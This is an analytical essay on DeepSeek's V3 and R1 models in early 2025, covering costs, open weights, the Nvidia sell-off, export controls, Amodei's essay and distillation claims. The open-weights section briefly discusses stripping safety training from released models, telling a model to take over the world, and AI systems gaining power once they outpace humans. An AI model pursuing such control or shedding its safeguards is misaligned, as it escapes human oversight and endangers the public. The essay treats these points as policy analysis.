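OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. R1 cost about $0.55 and $2.19, which is about 27 times cheaper on both. Mowshowitz accepted DeepSeek's rounder claim of 30 times, but said that R1's users also pay for the reasoning it writes before its answer. R1's own rough estimate was that this reasoning made up 60 to 80 per cent of its output. He therefore considered R1 only about 10 times cheaper for someone who wanted just the final answer.

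A reader correctly pointed out under the post that OpenAI's price list also counts o1's hidden reasoning as output. Both companies charge for reasoning, so R1 stays about 27 times cheaper as long as the two models write similar amounts. PlanBench gives a rough check because its costs cover everything each model wrote, and there R1 was 21 times cheaper than o1-preview. Claude Sonnet did badly on the same test but cost a fifth as much as R1 despite its higher price per token, presumably because it wrote far less.

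### What it cost to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figure that later alarmed investors, a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, not R1. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million hours of chip time for the main training, 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stages, a total of 2.788 million hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In December Mowshowitz called the figure "fair" as long as readers understood that it covered only computing, and thought $2 was if anything too high.

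By late January people were quoting the number as the full price of R1, and he listed what it left out:

- the cluster of chips, which DeepSeek had to assemble and tune closely to its software
- the engineers, and the research that taught them how to do it
- the work of collecting the data
- the step from V3 to R1

DeepSeek itself had written that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the preliminary experiments alone took two to four times as much computing as the reported run. He estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost around $500 million or more. That is a rough guess, since outside estimates of its chip stock ranged from the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100s.

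Others accused DeepSeek of lying. It said it had trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China after American export controls. According to a popular theory, it had secretly used up to 50,000 H100s. Mowshowitz mocked the idea that an AI company would never lie, but without better evidence he continued to believe the reported figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. This supports Mowshowitz's view because it explains the result without a hidden cluster, although the formulas can't show which chips DeepSeek used.

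In January, DeepSeek had not said what it cost to turn V3 into R1. Mowshowitz asked Claude, which estimated $2 million to $3 million, and he found that reasonable. DeepSeek released its first estimate with the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of chip time, R1 took 41,000 and creating the training examples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000, about a seventh to a tenth of Claude's estimate.

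The new number also misled people. CTV News ran the headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, but training R1 for that amount required already having V3. Training both cost about $5.9 million, which still excludes the items on Mowshowitz's list. Epoch AI complains in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that public discussion often confuses the two training phases.

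### "v3 Implies r1"

Mowshowitz argued that because the second phase was cheap, many organisations could from then on afford to turn an existing base model into a reasoning model. A company that releases a base model's weights is therefore in effect also releasing the reasoning version, without whatever safety training the company would have given it. Anyone judging whether a release is safe would have to consider what other people could build from it.

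The argument is stronger because R1 cost less than he estimated. The step from V3 to R1 cost about a twentieth as much as V3's training run. Once R1 was public, imitators could skip the reinforcement learning and train on R1's outputs, as DeepSeek had done with the smaller models. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis reported that a model trained on only 17,000 examples beat o1-preview. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

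The rule has limits. The base model must already be good enough. One researcher spent six months on a similar method two years too early, when base models were not yet ready for it. The gains are also uneven. R1 doubled V3's AIME score, from 39.2 to 79.8 per cent, but raised its score on real software repairs only from 42.0 to 49.2 per cent. The $294,000 covers only the successful runs of a skilled team, and DeepSeek published very little about the problems and checking programs it used. Mowshowitz allowed for such missing details and expected others to fill them in within a year or two.

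The rule also complicates the regulation Mowshowitz favoured. By the formulas above, V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 3% of the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked order. An American company could have trained V3 and R1 while the order was in force without having to report either under that threshold. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the thresholds worth worrying about were now lower, but saw no prospect of stricter rules under Trump.

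### The case against open weights

Mowshowitz objected to releasing model weights because nobody can take them back. Anyone who has them can strip out the safety training, a step he called trivial, and keep improving the model. He expected someone to then use it for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to tell it, for fun, to take over the world. He thought the only known protection against the worst of these uses was that models like R1 were not yet capable enough. He expected that to change, and DeepSeek's stated aim was to build AGI and release it openly.

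DeepSeek's researchers concede part of this, writing that further training could compromise a public model's safeguards. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and higher when a separate risk-control system is added, but someone who downloads the weights can leave that system out.

Supporters of open models reply that openness prevents a few companies or governments from controlling a powerful technology, and that it gives defenders the same tools as attackers. R1 provided some evidence for their case, since users could avoid DeepSeek's censorship and keep their data from the company, and outside scientists could test the company's claims. Mowshowitz granted that R1 would make life better in the short term. But he argued that defenders win only if they have a clear lead, use it and keep it indefinitely, and if attack is not much easier than defence.

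His answer on power was more original. He argued that spreading power empowers humans only while they are the most capable agents on the planet. Once AI systems are more capable, he thought, anyone who refuses to hand decisions to them will lose to someone who does, so spreading power will empower the AI systems. This is persuasive if AI systems will act as competitors, but many supporters of open models expect them to remain tools, and they were right about R1. Mowshowitz guessed that R1 raised the risk of catastrophe but that society would probably muddle through.

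## 27 to 31 January: the Nvidia sell-off, export controls and Amodei's essay

V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week before the stock market reacted to either. DeepSeek had released a free phone app on 11 January. By the investor Olivia Moore's count, it was soon getting about 300,000 downloads a day, roughly as many as Anthropic's Claude app had got in a month. On the morning of Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, as Aspan (2025) reported in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*. Mowshowitz thought people liked the app because it was good, was free, had no ads and let them watch the model reason. The panic then gave it free publicity.

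Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday. Nukta (2025) put the loss at close to $593 billion, a record for any company, and the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion. Free Press Journal's *After DeepSeek Fever, Nvidia Shares Bounce Back At Wall Street* gives closing prices of $118.42 on Monday and $128.86 on Tuesday, a rise of 8.8 per cent. A holding worth 100 on Friday was worth 83 on Monday and 90 on Tuesday, a recovery of about 43 per cent of the loss, which Mowshowitz rounded up to half.

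### Why Nvidia fell

Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's shares had moved in the wrong direction, and he bought more of them on the Monday. He reasoned that investors could have read about V3 weeks earlier and R1 days earlier, so any real effect on Nvidia should already have been in the price, and the only news was that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of a chart. He also expected better and cheaper AI to raise demand for chips.

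That second argument is the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's Satya Nadella invoked in a post as the sell-off began. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If a task needs only a tenth of the chip time it used to, demand for chips rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Mowshowitz expected them to, and expected AI companies to want still more chips for research. He acknowledged that someone who thinks AI is close to its limits, with a fixed list of uses, should conclude the opposite. But he thought people would buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips even if AI didn't advance beyond R1 for ten years, and that Nvidia could in any case sell every chip it made at the prices it had set.

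Mowshowitz blamed Nvidia's fall on sentiment and forced selling. Many people had bought the shares because the price kept rising and they were afraid of missing out. DeepSeek worsened sentiment, and investors who had borrowed to buy the shares had to sell as the price dropped. He pointed out that bitcoin had also fallen 5.4 per cent in 24 hours, though a cheap Chinese language model was no reason to sell it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called Nvidia's fall "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

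The case against Nvidia had been circulating all weekend. On 24 January, Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, posted a 12,000-word argument for betting against the shares. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he saw 35 people reading it the next day, before two investors with more than four million followers between them shared it. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, listed the advantages that Emanuel thought protected Nvidia, including CUDA, the software most AI programmers rely on, and very fast connections between chips.

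Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, explained how DeepSeek had weakened both of those advantages. American companies had always found it easiest to buy more and better Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's chips had slower connections between them, so its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and programmed them at a lower level than CUDA. Anyone willing to do that much work might get good results from a cheaper rival's chips. Thompson still expected the Jevons effect to outweigh this in the long run, but thought the shares faced uncertainty that the market had not priced in. Mowshowitz objected that share prices are supposed to already reflect the long run.

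Mowshowitz granted that investors might be overrating Nvidia's protection from competitors and called this a good argument. He rejected Emanuel's further claim that the industry had been "massively over-provisioning compute resources". The Jevons paradox applies only to the second claim, since the world could buy far more computing power and still buy less of it from Nvidia.

Another theory held that DeepSeek had nothing to do with the sell-off. After the market closed on Monday, Trump threatened tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's. Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* that someone had probably tipped off traders. He admitted he could not prove it, but noted that Nvidia did not fall again once the threat was public, as though the price already reflected it. Yudkowsky also suspected insiders with political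 access. Mowshowitz replied that Trump had raised the idea before and was probably bluffing, and that such a threat could not justify a 17 per cent fall. If informed selling had caused the fall, the price should have stayed low when the news came out, so Tuesday's recovery is strong evidence for Mowshowitz's view. AMD also relies on TSMC but fell only 6 per cent, and a reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that American electricity companies, which import no chips, had lost more than 20 per cent.

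His purchase looked bad in April 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell below $100 as Trump announced wider tariffs. By October it had become the first company to reach a $5 trillion valuation, about 70 per cent above its value at Monday's close. Fortune reported that a few sceptics worried about how much Nvidia was financing its own customers. Its customers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year. Mowshowitz had correctly predicted that American companies would not cut back. Whether they have overbuilt depends on what the data centres earn.

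### Did scale still matter?

The journalist Karen Hao wrote that DeepSeek had shown that relentless scaling is neither the only nor the best way to develop AI. Mowshowitz and several researchers he quoted thought she had misread the evidence. V3 is one of the largest open models, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to scale, and a company with more chips could copy the method and get further.

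Amodei illustrated the point with invented figures. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Doubling efficiency cuts the cost of reaching 40 per cent to $5 million, while a company that keeps spending $10 million reaches about 46 per cent. Amodei claims that companies always choose the better model because more intelligence is worth so much to them.

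Hao could accept the arithmetic and still ask whether the extra six points are worth the money. But her claim was about the best way to develop AI, and DeepSeek had not compared its run with a larger one that used the same method. Mowshowitz suggested that Meta, whose open models DeepSeek had just overtaken, ask what would happen if it used V3's methods with $5.5 billion of compute instead of $5.5 million.

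### Export controls

Mowshowitz rejected the common view that V3 proved American export controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. He expected the gap to widen as American companies moved to newer chips. DeepSeek was also following a path that OpenAI had already found, which takes much less compute than finding it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in November that access to chips was what held the company back.

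Critics argued that the chip shortage had made DeepSeek better. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress while costing American companies sales. Thompson thought that DeepSeek's engineering made sense only for a company limited to H800s, and that China could apply the same techniques to Huawei's chips.

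Mowshowitz and Amodei both supported the controls but disagreed about how far they had caused DeepSeek's innovations. Mowshowitz agreed that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be efficient but said it was still a serious handicap. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause, because he thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. Thompson's technical evidence favours Mowshowitz, at least for the work on communication between chips. It doesn't show that DeepSeek gained overall from the shortage, and Thompson wrote that DeepSeek would do better with more compute.

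Washington had justified the controls on military grounds, but Lee argued that if a capable model needs only a couple of thousand chips, nobody can keep such models from the Chinese army. He suspected that the controls would in practice slow China's whole economy and create a lot of ill will. Amodei answered that they were never meant to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion.

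Mowshowitz wrote that Trump would certainly not respond to an impressive Chinese model by letting China buy American chips. For a few months he seemed to be right. The administration was already considering a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, and in April 2025 it stopped those sales by requiring licences. Thompson then wrote that Nvidia would apparently never be allowed to sell AI accelerators to China again.

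Trump reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a better chip than the H800s DeepSeek had used, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, with case-by-case review. The controls on Nvidia's best chips remained, but Mowshowitz had been wrong to expect that officials would see selling chips to China as foolish. Some of them came to accept Nvidia's argument that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers.

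He also "fully" expected DeepSeek to release V4 and R2 during 2025, and both to be far better than V3 and R1. Neither appeared that year. DeepSeek instead released stronger models under the old names, including a new R1 in May and V3.2 in December. V3.1, released in August, could answer with or without a long chain of thought, which reduced the need for a separate R2. The Financial Times reported that month that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which is some evidence that the export controls were having an effect. Mowshowitz was right that American companies would also have much better models by the end of the year than they had in January.

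### Amodei's essay

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He also guessed that V3 was about half as good as the leading American models, which were up to a year old, measured by the compute needed to reach each level. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as those models if costs followed the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3's cost was roughly what he would have expected.

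Both inputs are Amodei's own judgements about a competitor. In 2020 his team published an estimate that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be only about 3.4 times, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei used the higher, fourfold figure because the older one left out hardware and other efficiency gains, and because he believed progress had sped up. His conclusion that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" is plausible, but it depends on the fourfold figure.

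Mowshowitz was largely inclined to agree with the cost analysis, and he agreed that the controls were working and that Washington should enforce them. He objected to Amodei's purpose for them. Amodei wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, both it and America would have extremely powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not get the chips, he wrote, only America and its allies would have such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, their temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

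Mowshowitz read Amodei's essay as a call to race into recursive self-improvement to dominate China, and found it "rather alarming and deeply disappointing" from a company founded to make AI safe. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host, counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all of them about exports. The essay never mentions safety or alignment. Mowshowitz's reading is harsher than the text. Amodei called a durable lead a possibility, and said that he wanted to prevent military dominance and that everyone should share in the medical and economic benefits. But he did present self-improving AI as a way to stay ahead, and did not mention its dangers.

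Amodei explained his reasons more fully in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He argued that if the United States and China are level, neither can risk slowing down, and American politicians will reject safety laws for fear of losing. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies could spend six months making their systems safe. He preferred to gain a lead by holding China back, because moving faster would leave less time for care. He admitted that "it may be futile". He thought governments should try to cooperate with China and that a treaty might make things 10 per cent safer, but he had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised the subject.

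This is a safety argument for the controls, and it answers much of Mowshowitz's complaint. Its weak point is the six months. Amodei wrote of America as a single competitor, but Mowshowitz pointed out that several American companies were racing one another. A wider lead over China gives Anthropic no reason to pause if OpenAI won't. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the companies, but no such law existed, and Trump had just revoked the order that made companies report their largest training runs.

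### The distillation accusation

That week OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence", and Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said the Chinese "stole things". The investor Vinod Khosla said one of his start-ups had found R1 making the same mistakes as o1.

Mowshowitz found the complaint very funny coming from OpenAI and thought it mattered little. He wrote that DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of service, but that nobody could prevent this sort of copying and that models trained in similar ways will make similar mistakes. He considered V3 the real achievement and said it was "definitely not distillation at all".

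That was too confident, because DeepSeek's published methods could not rule out that some of V3's training text came from other companies' models. Thompson thought it would be odd if DeepSeek hadn't used GPT-4o or Claude to produce training text, since he assumed nearly everyone did. DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they denied distilling deliberately. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, put R1 on its own cloud platform the same week.

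### The fear of a missile gap

Mowshowitz was much more worried about how America would react than about DeepSeek itself. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the country built more missiles. He feared that a false belief in a Chinese lead would make the government and AI companies drop any safety work that slowed them down.

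He had some evidence by the end of the week. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call for our industries". Altman praised R1 and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, which Mowshowitz took to mean fewer precautions. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning both AI technology exports to China and imports from it, and Mowshowitz asked how both could be a problem. He was just as opposed to people who wanted to abolish the export controls or publish the weights of America's best models, and called those ideas surrender to China and to the AIs.

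On Monday 27 January, though, Mowshowitz had conceded part of the case for racing to build AGI. If DeepSeek really could build AGI, meant to give it away and had Beijing's support, and if no deal were possible, he asked, "What choice do we have?" His condemnation of Amodei's essay on Friday 31 January therefore relied heavily on the chance of a deal.

He thought China had its own reasons to want one, because the Communist Party wants to stay in control and cannot control an AGI that anyone can download and modify. He guessed that DeepSeek's success had taken the government by surprise and that it would have to choose between openness and control within two years. Liang had said that DeepSeek would not close its models because building a strong technical ecosystem "first" was more important. Mowshowitz took "first" as a sign that this could change, though R1's answer, when he asked it to translate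 the Chinese, described the statement as a lasting commitment. DeepSeek had also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments similar to those that Western companies had made in Seoul. He called this a very good sign that agreements were possible, but noted that the commitments bound DeepSeek to very little.

Mowshowitz therefore wanted Washington to talk to Beijing ("Pick Up the Phone"), keep the export controls, let more engineers immigrate, and require American labs to be open about what they were training. Amodei was more doubtful about talks, but he told ChinaTalk that very strong evidence of danger might change both governments' minds, and that anyone who wants a pause should first work on producing it. Mowshowitz hoped that transparency from the labs would produce such evidence.
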